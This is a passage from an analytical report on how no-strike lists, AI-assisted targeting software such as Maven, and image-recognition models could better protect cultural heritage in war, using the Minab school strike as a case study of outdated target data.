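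The strike that damaged Golestan Palace shows why it matters whether a database records boundaries or only points. It hit Arg Square, in the palace's buffer zone, the area around a World Heritage site where planning rules usually restrict development. A buffer zone does not make an attack inside it unlawful, but if the database includes the zone's boundary, software can send any aim point within it to a person for review. If the database has only a single point for the palace, the software would treat the square like any other part of central Tehran. UNESCO's statement mentions coordinates but not boundaries.

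### A short list or a long one

Commanders may actually read a short list. The Antiquities Coalition (2019), an American campaign group, argues that the 1954 Convention's universal protection is also its greatest weakness, because it makes no single site stand out and gives planners no priorities. Stone warns that a short list will almost certainly lead to the loss of important property, but that armed forces may ignore a long one as an impossible constraint.

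A no-strike list can be very long, but officers must review each match, and their attention is limited. During the Second World War an American commission listed some 40,000 cultural properties, including many archives and libraries, and distributed the information to Allied forces on paper. Software can search a list many times longer almost instantly. But in the centre of Odesa nearly every aim point would produce a match, and an officer who sees fifty identical warnings in a day may stop reading them.

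The better solution is a long list with different levels of review. The Convention protects local heritage as well as famous monuments, so leaving a site off for convenience has no legal basis. A match with a provincial museum could go to the duty legal adviser, and a match with a site under enhanced protection to the highest operational headquarters. Commanders' maps could still show only the most important sites, provided that commanders did not assume everything else may be attacked.

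### Whether to publish the locations

Rosén warns that international concern can attract the destruction it is meant to prevent. The Taliban at Bamiyan, Islamic State at Palmyra and Ansar Dine in Timbuktu all destroyed heritage partly to provoke the outside world. Citing unpublished research, Rosén says Islamic State's propaganda had not mentioned Palmyra's ruins until UNESCO and others expressed alarm about them.

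This is an argument against publicity more than against sharing coordinates. Those groups controlled the ground and did not need a database to find a colossal statue or a ruined city. Keeping the coordinates of Golestan Palace secret does not protect it either, since anyone can find it on a map. Secrecy is useful for places that are hard to find, such as a warehouse holding evacuated paintings or a burial mound that looters have not discovered.

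An enemy may also exploit the list by sheltering near the sites on it. Jux and Parker write that combatants have operated near cultural property because they expected NATO not to strike there. The enemy does not need coordinates for this, but would benefit from knowing which sites the attacker has listed and how strictly the attacker avoids striking them. So a culture ministry could publish its register of monuments, and give the locations of refuges and unexcavated sites only to armed forces, through UNESCO or another intermediary. The forces could keep their own lists and review rules secret.

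A ministry that gives an enemy the address of its evacuated manuscripts, even confidentially, is relying on that enemy's good faith. If it doubts that good faith, it may reasonably keep the address secret and accept the risk of an accidental strike.

### Sites that no register contains

Registers are always incomplete, even when the compiler is diligent and has good academic contacts. Heritage Key describes how an American sergeant in Iraq compared about 300 known sites with a university project's 700. Together they came to 800 sites, about one in fifteen of the country's roughly 12,000.

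The Joint Chiefs allow commands to list a site before anyone has verified it, and call early listing prudent if the site is at risk. This rule suits heritage well, because a patrol that finds carved stones, or a librarian who reports that a collection has moved to a school basement, can prompt a provisional entry the same day. Software should then block strikes on the site until a person has reviewed them, as it would for a verified site. An analyst should have a deadline for confirming or deleting the entry, so that rumours and duplicates don't pile up.

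For regions with many unrecorded archaeological sites, experts could also outline areas where remains are likely. The outline would not prohibit strikes there, but planners would first have to check recent images or ask an archaeologist. This would help prevent an area with no listed sites from being mistaken for one that had been surveyed and found empty.

### A model entry for a walled old town

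At a minimum, an American no-strike list gives each site's country, identification number, record status, category code, name and coordinates, and the method used to derive the coordinates. Software needs more information to handle an old town, which covers a large area and contains many buildings that differ in legal status. The entry below is for an invented town.

| Field | Entry | How software uses it |
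|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record 0147; name in the local script and two transliterations | Finds duplicate records |
| Type | Group of buildings; Category I | Selects the right review procedure |
| Outline | Polygon along the outer edge of the town ditch | Tests whether an aim point is inside |
| Position accuracy | Stereo satellite images; error of up to 3 metres | Widens the outline by the possible error |
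| Heritage buffer | Second polygon, from the culture ministry's plan | Flags aim points in the historic surroundings |
| Review distance | 500 metres beyond the outline | Sends nearby strikes for a damage estimate |
| Linked records | Citadel, manuscript library, main mosque and 20 others | Applies the stricter rule where one exists |
| Legal status | Town: general protection. Citadel: enhanced protection | Identifies the level of command that must review |
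| Military use | None known inside the walls; barracks outside the north gate has its own target record | Keeps the barracks separate from the town |
| Sources | National register; checked by a university archaeologist | Shows a reviewer whom to ask |
| Verification | Verified | Separates confirmed from provisional entries |
| Last checked | Outline: 3 September 2026. Legal status: 1 November 2026. Military use: 28 November 2026 | Warns when a field is out of date |

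The entry has three dates because some of its contents become outdated faster than others. With a single "last checked" date, old information about military use would look current after someone corrected the outline.

The heritage buffer and the review distance also have different purposes. The buffer comes from a planning map and may be wide on one side of the town and narrow on the other. The review distance depends on the weapon, so 500 metres is a placeholder until planners know which one they would use. An attack within either area is not automatically unlawful.

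Legal status here means how the site is registered. The treaties that bind the attacker depend on the conflict, so the list of them belongs in the operation's settings, where a lawyer can update it once for every site. Because the records are linked, an analyst can also make smaller corrections. If the library moves its manuscripts, for example, the analyst can add a record for their new location and leave the old town's outline unchanged.

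## Checking proposed targets against the list

Putting an old town on a no-strike list protects it only if someone checks proposed targets against the list. An officer who handles three targets a day can do that on a map, but a force that handles hundreds needs software. Protection then depends on how far around each target the software searches, which data it searches, and what people do when it finds a protected site.

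### Searching around a target

Palantir, an American data company, supplies targeting software to the US military. One function, the Collateral Concern Check, looks for civilian and protected places near a proposed target. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns* describes such checks as a deliberate step before a force approves and carries out an operation.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a Palantir engineer explained how the software checks a proposed target. The user sets a radius around the target and selects the data sets to search, and the software finds any entries inside the circle. The global no-strike list is always included. Commanders can add other data sets and run the check several times during targeting.

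This flexibility suits a product that many commands use for different operations, but it also means that two commands with identical software can give the same museum very different protection. If a provincial museum is in the national heritage register but not on the no-strike list, a command that searches both will find it. A command that searches only the no-strike list will get an empty result and may conclude that no protected site is nearby, although the result shows only that the selected data contain no entry within the chosen distance.

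The no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir proposes adding newer data, such as phone locations and recent photographs from social media or aid groups. An optional AI tool can search this data for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects each finding before it counts in the check. For heritage, the tool might be most useful for collections that have been moved, because their new location may appear online before it appears in any register. But an enemy could post a false report to shield a barracks, so someone still has to judge whether the post is genuine.

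### A large site recorded as a single point

According to Palantir's *Geometry-Based Collateral Concern Candidate*, the company's data model has one type of entry for places with a recorded shape and another for places with only a point. This difference can determine whether a search finds a large monument.

A database might record a palace complex 400 metres long only by its centre point. If a planner proposes a target 250 metres from that point, along the complex's long axis, the target is 50 metres from the end wall. A search within 100 metres of the target finds nothing, because the only recorded point is 250 metres away. If the database held the complex's outline, the software would measure the distance to the nearest part of it and report a match at 50 metres.

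Aim points inside the walls can escape the search too:

| Distance of aim point from centre | Where the aim point is | 100 m search, centre point only | 100 m search, outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Inside the complex | Match | Match |
| 150 m | Inside, 50 m from the end wall | Nothing | Match |
| 250 m | Outside, 50 m from the end wall | Nothing | Match |
| 350 m | Outside, 150 m from the end wall | Nothing | Nothing |

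If the list gives only a centre point, the search misses the outer 100 metres at each end of the complex, together half its length, so a planner could aim at the palace itself and see no warning.

A wider search can catch every target within 100 metres of the end walls, but in a historic city it will also return many places that are in no danger. The planner needs a radius of 300 metres, which is the 200 metres from the centre to the wall plus the 100 metres of interest. This search covers nine times as much ground as one with a 100-metre radius, about 28 hectares instead of 3. If the complex is only 100 metres wide, the search will also flag targets as far as 250 metres from its long side walls. The radius also has to change with the size of the site, so a complex 600 metres long would need 400 metres.

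A better stopgap is to store with each point the distance to the farthest part of the site, and have the software add that distance to the search radius. The search would then no longer miss sites because of their size, but it would still give needless warnings beside long, narrow ones. Storing each site's outline solves both problems. The software should still add a margin for error. If the outline could be off by 10 metres and the target's position by 5, a 100-metre search should extend to 115 metres.

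### Maven and the Israeli systems

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main AI platform for targeting, and Palantir is its lead software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives one of the fullest public accounts of it. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts are responsible for validating the labels. The user can then compare the available aircraft or missiles, order a strike and watch its effects in the same program.

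Maven also generates targets by cross-referencing public and classified information, including the military databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Defense One (2026). An error in those databases can therefore lead to an error in the proposed targets. At the time of the Iran campaign, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Claude let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and looked for patterns in large numbers of detections.

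CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Much less is known about the checks. Palantir's product sheet for Target Workbench, its target-management application, mentions links to the no-strike list and alerts about ageing intelligence. Central Command has not published what radius it used in Iran, which data sets it searched or how many matches it overrode, so nobody outside the military can tell whether the target near Golestan Palace produced a warning.

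Israel's targeting systems are known mainly from journalists' reports. Yuval Abraham's investigations for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, published in 2023 and 2024 and based on interviews with intelligence officers, describe two of them. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, so it is more directly relevant to heritage. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, but a strike on one of them can also destroy a historic house they are in. No public account appears to explain how either system's output is compared with a list of cultural sites.

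*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Israel builds "banks" of targets before a conflict and uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI to generate new targets in Gaza once it had worked through its prewar list. Israel reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike on a Hamas operative from one to 15. Israel's military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and comply with the law. If the reports are right, even a perfectly accurate check would have stopped fewer strikes after the change, because some warnings that would previously have stopped a strike no longer did.

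### The strike on the school in Minab

The best-documented failure of target data in the recent wars involved the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was not a monument or a museum, but the case is relevant here because reporters and officials have described in unusual detail how a wrong record went uncorrected until the strike.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Walls built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, according to satellite images NPR reviewed. Chennamkulath mentions separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above years before the attack. The school was also easy to find online. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, cites a Reuters investigation that found dozens of photographs of the pupils there and a listing for the school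 in a local business directory.

American target data still showed the building as a Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. A letter published by Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) complains that they kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target and asks the Pentagon why nobody heeded the analyst.

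The DIA had other priorities. It had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). That may explain why a small naval site got little scrutiny, but the force still had several chances to find the error before the strike:

- The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
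- American doctrine has an optional step, target vetting, that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.
- Reviewers normally look at a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

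Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not discussed this target with Israel's military beforehand, so Israel did not provide another check.

The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war. The school had just told parents to collect their children, and many parents were still on their way when the first missile hit at about 11:20. Staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that a second strike hit that room directly. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, and Iranian state media had earlier reported 168.

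### What American officials have acknowledged

An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The New York Times reported that by 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Publicly, President Trump said Iran was probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility. He described the site as an active Guard base.

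An officer from outside Central Command led a fuller investigation and submitted a report in April. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command still held it in July. By then nobody had asked the DIA for the detailed review that normally follows a major strike, in which analysts go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. One official said the outside investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Another source said both could have been done at the same time. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigation's interviews had revealed, although the information could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings again on 13 July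 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The most recent detailed account of the findings came from Bloomberg in September. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The officials were unnamed, and the Pentagon had not released the full investigation. Their descriptions closely match earlier reporting about the old record and the skipped warnings, but the part about AI is harder to reconcile with that reporting.

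### How far AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the compound had probably come from a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, not from an AI search. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this base was known and fixed. The New York Times also reported that investigators had examined AI and other new technology and thought they were unlikely to be the cause.

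The reports also conflict over what the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest.

These accounts are partly compatible. AI cannot have caused the original mistake, because the record was already wrong in 2019, before Maven had a language model. But reliance on AI could have let the mistake through in 2026. Staff may have assumed that somebody had checked a target because it was on the screen, or the pace that Maven made possible may have left no time for the alerts. The commanders' alleged reason, expediency, fits the second explanation. It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school or only displayed an old list entry. The outdated record is by far the better-supported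 cause. AI's contribution is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the September account.

### What the Minab case means for cultural sites

Old military buildings often become museums. If an army leaves a fort and a city puts its art collection there, an enemy's target database may still list the building as a barracks. The error could be harder to spot than the one in Minab, since a museum has no playground to suggest civilian use and a war museum may display tanks in its yard. A no-strike entry is of little use if planners consult only the old target record. Software should compare the target database with the no-strike list whenever either changes, and send any building that appears in both to an analyst.

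The analyst's note from 2019 has an equivalent in heritage work. A culture ministry or university may know that a barracks has become a museum, but that knowledge has no effect until it reaches the database that planners use. Similarly, a radius search around the naval base in Minab would have found the school only if one of the selected data sets included it. The business directory included it, and an online map might have, but the no-strike list apparently did not.

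The Minab case has little bearing on famous monuments. Chehel Sotoun's function has not changed, and planners don't need a new satellite image to know that it is a palace. It was endangered by a strike on another building nearby, a risk that an accurate record can flag but cannot prevent. The special rules for cultural property were not the deciding issue at Minab either. A force that has mistaken a museum for a barracks will not consider whether military necessity requires attacking a museum.

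### How long reviewers have

If one team reviews 1,000 targets in a day, working around the clock without breaks, it has about 86 seconds for each, which is enough for a reviewer to read a summary and look at one image. If twenty teams divide the targets between them, each team has about 29 minutes per target, and a reviewer could compare the image with an older one, search an online map and perhaps telephone a specialist.

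The calculation exaggerates the pressure in one respect, because many targets on the first day of a war are deliberate ones that staff have prepared for months or years, and most of the review should have happened by then. The average pace in Iran was also lower than on the first day. At 13,000 targets in 38 days, twenty teams would have had about 84 minutes per target. But reviewers must also review proposals they reject, and the pace may rise. RUSI quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would leave twenty teams less than ten minutes per target.

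The school case shows that preparation does not guarantee a good review. Staff had years to examine the target and confirmed it several times, but they had neither a recent image next to an old one nor the analyst's note. Albergotti makes the same point about the final look before the strike, writing that reviewers had little reason to doubt the record without older images for comparison.

The number of people matters as well as the time. CSIS cites an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might recognise a building. Michigan Public reports that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties after cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Nobody has reported how many people, if any, it had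 assigned to protecting heritage.

Software can also help by separating the proposals that match an entry on the no-strike list from those that don't. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals match. Twenty teams have 480 working hours between them in a day. If they spend ten minutes on each proposal without a match, they use 150 hours and have 330 left, or more than three hours for every match. That would be enough for a lawyer and an archaeologist to examine a strike beside a monument properly. The weakness is in the other 900 proposals, which would presumably have included the school in Minab. A ten-minute review would have saved the school only if the reviewer had used the time to open a current image.

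### Automation bias and its opposite

People do not question a machine just because they have time to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's suggestions too readily and to overlook problems it has not flagged. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which volunteers did a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even though other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring the instruments.

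A heritage check makes the first kind of error more likely. A reviewer who has seen the software catch every listed church will soon assume that no warning means no church. The risk may grow as the list improves, because reviewers will see fewer surprises that keep them alert.

Automation bias varies with people's experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the study is only indirect evidence about military targeting. It suggests that a short introductory course could worsen the bias if it gives reviewers confidence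 in the software but no practice in finding its mistakes.

Evidence from actual targeting is thinner. Officers told +972 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes that account and says its systems only help analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

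Defenders of the software reply that people missed the school in Minab and that a machine might have found it. This is a strong argument. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have turned up the school, and that image-comparison software could have spotted the new walls. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag such anomalies for a person to examine. Fatigue does not affect a program, even after 800 targets. The same comparison would also find a fort that is now a museum with visitor reviews.

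It would also produce false alarms, since online maps contain mistakes and a café called "The Barracks" is not a military site. More importantly, the platform had already done part of this job before the strike by warning that the intelligence was old, and by CNN's account commanders went ahead. Better detection would have changed that decision only if its warning had been harder to ignore.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If Maven frees even half of the gathering time for analysis, reviewers could examine each target far more thoroughly. In Iran the United States evidently used much of the time saved to hit more targets. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict,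 quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to assess a target's surroundings thoroughly. Commanders decide how to balance the two, and they can set a minimum review time as easily as a daily number of targets.

### Blocks, overrides and repeated checks

A check can either warn the user or block the target until somebody has resolved the conflict. Warnings are more practical in a dense city such as Odesa, but commanders in a hurry are more likely to disregard them, as reportedly happened before Minab. A sensible system would block any aim point inside a protected outline and any target whose supporting intelligence is too old, and would only give a warning when a protected site is nearby. Blocking every nearby match would stop so many strikes that users would soon look for ways to bypass the system.

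Lifting a block should require the agreement of someone outside the chain of command that provides targets, such as a legal adviser with access to a heritage specialist. High rank alone is not enough, because the people who reportedly went past the warnings in Iran were senior commanders under pressure to provide targets. Each override should also apply to only one target. CNN's sources described commanders who bypassed warnings about potential targets in Iran generally, and a separate decision on each would at least have made somebody open the file on the school. For sites under the Second Protocol, the officer who lifts the block must also have the rank that the Protocol requires.

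Every target record also needs an expiry date, counted from the date of its newest evidence. If each review restarts the count, a record can stay valid for decades while reviewers look at the same old image. Staff revalidated the building in Minab several times, yet The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The time limit should depend on how quickly the target could change. A force might require an image from the past month for a fixed building and from the past few minutes for a vehicle.

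When a target record expires, the force should not strike until somebody has renewed it, but a museum whose no-strike entry expires should stay protected while somebody checks the entry. A single rule that deleted all old records would remove protection from the sites that nobody had checked recently.

Finally, the check has to run again just before the strike, using the latest list and the final aim point. Since the planner's search, an analyst may have added a site, a collection may have moved, or the target may have driven into an old town. Repeating the search takes seconds. A cruise missile aimed at a fixed building has its coordinates before launch, so the check should run again then, while the strike can still be stopped by not firing. A loitering munition has no final aim point until it finds a target, so it must carry the protected outlines on board and reject any aim point inside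 them.

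## Recognising cultural sites from sensor images, and testing whether a system can

A munition that carries the outlines of protected sites can avoid only the sites that somebody has recorded. The two lists that an American sergeant compared in Iraq covered about one site in fifteen. To spare the others, a force would need software that recognises cultural sites in images, either at headquarters days before a strike or on the weapon in its last seconds of flight. Software can do this for some kinds of site, but other kinds have no recognisable features in an image.

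### What sensors measure and what makes a site cultural

A camera records reflected light, so it needs a clear line of sight and works poorly at night or in bad weather. A thermal camera records heat. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives an object's distance and some idea of its size and shape. Laser scanning from the air measures the height of the ground precisely enough to reveal low walls and terraces, often under trees.

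Some weapons combine different kinds of sensor. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches a radius of about 150 metres with infrared and radar sensors. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match its target profile.

Sensor images don't directly show the history, meaning or valuable contents that make a building cultural property, so software has to rely on visible features that tend to accompany them.

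A domed mosque is easy to recognise because its dome and minarets are distinctive from above and there are plenty of photographs to train a model on. Like the American category codes, the software would identify only the building's function. That is good enough for a first check, because attackers owe special care even to an ordinary village mosque. Deciding whether the stricter rules for cultural property apply requires consulting a record or an expert.

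Buried settlements are harder to recognise. In Iraq, people rebuilt mud-brick towns on the same spot for centuries, and the debris formed mounds known as tells, which are often visible from the air. A settlement that left no mound may show up only as a faint change in soil or crops, or not at all.

A modern archive building can be impossible to recognise from sensor images. It looks like an office block from above, and better training would not help because the manuscripts inside don't change its shape, and any effect they have on its temperature could also come from a server room. War makes such cases more common because collections are moved into storage. By mid-March 2026 Iran had moved more than 50,000 artefacts to secure storage, according to Iran Daily's *Iran moves 50,000 artifacts to secure vaults*. A detector that worked perfectly on museums would flag the buildings the artefacts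 had left and miss the vaults that now held them.

### How well current models find archaeological sites

About a quarter of the machine-learning case studies reviewed in *Machine learning applications in archaeological practices* (2025) involved finding structures, and half of those used laser data. The measures that matter most for targeting are recall, the share of real sites that the model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real sites.

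Pistola, Orrù and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ming backwards*, tested a model on tells in Abu Ghraib, a district west of Baghdad. They had 88 images with a tell and 120 without, each covering a square two kilometres wide. They kept 20 images for the final test, eight of which contained a tell. Trained on modern satellite images alone, the model found four of the eight and raised one false alarm, a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 80 percent. When they added American spy-satellite photographs from the 1960s and early 1970s, it found seven of the eight, again with one false alarm, so both measures rose to 88 percent.

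The old photographs helped because farms, canals and suburbs have since covered much of the landscape. Of the 81 sites the team confirmed on the ground, 31 were completely destroyed and another 19 had lost more than half their area. A force that searches only current images will therefore miss many buried sites, some of which may still hold remains.

The fieldwork also tested the model on places that nobody had labelled. Archaeologists had already picked out 88 candidates by eye, and 77 proved to be real sites. The model was highly confident about eight more places, and four of them were real. This test was harder than the first because the archaeologists had already picked out the obvious sites. It was also closer to what a force would want the model to do, which is to find sites that experts have missed.

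*Needles in the Landscape* (2025), a study at the ancient city of Sagalassos in south-western Turkey, shows how misleading a single score can be. It compares ways of predicting where sites lie when only a few are known, and checks them against an independent survey. The figures below are for the Late Antique period, which had 113 known sites. Precision is calculated from the published recall and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

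| Method | Recall | Precision (approximate) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 15% | 100% | 0.26 |
| LAMAP, an existing probability model | 64% | 98% | 0.78 |
| Pseudolabelling, which also trains on the model's own guesses about unlabelled land | 83% | 92% | 0.87 |
| A variant that marked everything as a site | 100% | 91% | 0.96 |

The useless method in the last row, which marks every location as a site, has the best F1 score. Its precision is 91 percent only because about 91 percent of the test locations were sites. Pseudolabelling has much better recall than its serious rivals, but its precision is barely higher than marking everything. Another published measure is the chance that a model ranks a random site above a random empty place. Guessing would score 0.5, pseudolabelling scores 0.60 and LAMAP scores 0.88. An archaeologist who doesn't want to overlook anything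 might still prefer pseudolabelling, while an officer with little time to check alarms would probably do better with LAMAP.

Models do better when a person has already outlined the site. The best model in *Satellite-Based Detection of Looted Archaeological Sites Using Machine Learning* (2026) reached an F1 score of 0.93 at telling whether a site had been looted. Masking out the site's surroundings accounted for 0.30 to 0.46 of that score, but an unlisted site has no outline to use as a mask.

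All these results are for archaeological remains, so they provide little evidence of how well software would pick out a provincial museum or a historic house in a city. Pistola and colleagues also consider sites without mounds difficult to detect at present, because such sites have no recurring shape and there are few labelled examples.

### How results change in a new region

Armed forces are likely to have the fewest labelled images of the places they need them for, such as an enemy's provinces. A model trained on images from elsewhere may do worse there.

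Pistola and colleagues trained their models on 4,934 site outlines from southern Iraq, then tested them on Abu Ghraib before and after retraining them on local images. They scored the results pixel by pixel, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Retraining raised the score of the model using both modern and old images from 46 to 56, and that of the model using only old images from 32 to 47. The model using only modern images stayed at about 35, so local training did not help where the mounds had vanished from the pictures.

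Both areas lie on the same floodplain and have the same kind of site, so this is a mild test of whether the model transfers. Even so, a cruder measure of overlap barely showed the difference, rising only from 84 to 86 for the combined model. The team warns that this measure can be high even when the model is no better at recognising mounds. A buyer who saw only that figure would conclude that the model had transferred well.

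Conditions can also differ sharply over a short distance. *Multi-level latent-diffusion adaptation for cross-region point cloud segmentation of ancient terraces* (2026) uses laser data from two areas of northern Colombia about 18 kilometres apart. Terraces cover about 6.5 percent of the mapped land at Teyuna (Ciudad Perdida), where restorers have kept many of them in good shape, and about 1.5 percent at Miraflores. The laser data from the two areas also differ.

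The difference in density would matter even if a model performed equally well in both places. Suppose it correctly marks 90 percent of terraced ground and wrongly marks 5 percent of the rest. Of the ground it marked, 56 percent would be terraced at Teyuna but only 22 percent at Miraflores, because terraces cover a smaller share of Miraflores.

### What an alarm means when protected buildings are rare

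The same effect is stronger in a city. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 buildings are protected cultural property, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of both protected and ordinary buildings.

- Of the 100 protected buildings, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 ordinary buildings, it wrongly flags 5 percent, or 495.
- It therefore raises 590 alarms, of which 95 are right. That is 16 percent, or about one in six.

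In general, if *p* is the share of buildings that are protected, *r* the recall and *f* the share of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged, the precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same detector, the result depends heavily on the district:

| Protected buildings among 10,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
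| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |

The Abu Ghraib result changes in the same way. Eight of the 20 test squares contained a tell, a far higher share than in most landscapes. If only 1 percent of squares contained a tell and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 88 percent to about 10 percent.

A force needs a detector mainly for sites that are not on its no-strike list, and these are rarer still. If the list already contains 90 of the city's 100 protected buildings, the detector should find nine or ten new ones and raise the same 495 false alarms. Only about one new alarm in 53 would be right. Even this is optimistic, because the buildings experts left off the list are probably less conspicuous than the ones they included.

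Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on how long each takes to review and who is reviewing them. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, all 590 would take about 98 hours. A staff preparing a campaign could manage that, but one officer in the middle of it could not. The force can reduce the work by running the detector only on buildings near proposed targets, or by raising the detector's threshold, though a higher threshold will miss more sites. Reviewing a wrongly flagged garage takes ten minutes, whereas missing an archive may lead to its destruction, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each additional site found.

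False alarms matter more when the detector looks for things to attack. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches for 100 rocket launchers among 10,000 vehicles with the same 95 percent accuracy. If it attacked everything it flagged, it would hit 495 other vehicles. A detector accurate enough to pause a strike can therefore be far too inaccurate to start one. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes, would not change this calculation.

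### The blue shield as a sign for machines

Article 6 of the 1954 Convention (UNESCO text) allows cultural property to bear a distinctive emblem "so as to facilitate its recognition". Blue Shield International's *Hague Convention 70th Anniversary* (2024) shows three versions of this emblem, the blue shield, one each for general, special and enhanced protection. Software would have to recognise all three.

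Iran used the emblem widely in 2026. By 10 March, state media were reporting that more than 120 museums and several historic buildings had it, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Deploys 'Blue Shields' Amid US-Israeli Strikes*. Five days later, Iran's state news agency said that most major heritage sites had it too.

The emblem did not prevent damage. Officials in Lorestan province told local media that a strike on 8 March hit the perimeter of the Falak-ol-Aflak citadel in Khorramabad, which already carried the emblem. They said the strike destroyed the provincial heritage department, seriously damaged the archaeology and anthropology museums and injured five staff, but left the main castle undamaged (Geranpayeh, 2026, *Unesco sites in Iranian city of Isfahan damaged by US-Israel strikes*). Several other damaged buildings in Iran also carried the emblem, according to Sinaiee (2026, *War leaves its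 mark on Iran's cultural heritage*).

These cases do not show whether any attacker saw the emblem and ignored it. At Khorramabad, the attacker may have been aiming at a neighbouring building. A perfect emblem detector would then have found the citadel, but that would not have settled whether the strike could go ahead. For the other buildings, the answer depends partly on whether the emblem went up before planners last looked at an image.

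A more basic problem is that a sign may be too small for the sensor to resolve. A shield five metres wide spans ten pixels in a satellite image with half-metre pixels, which might be enough to recognise it. In an image with five-metre pixels, it fills a single pixel and cannot be distinguished from the roof. A small plaque beside the door is not visible from above. Hinck and colleagues estimate that sensors can read such passive signs from roughly 100 metres away, though a large sign on a roof should be readable from further. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, and if it is flying to stored coordinates, it may not scan for signs at all.

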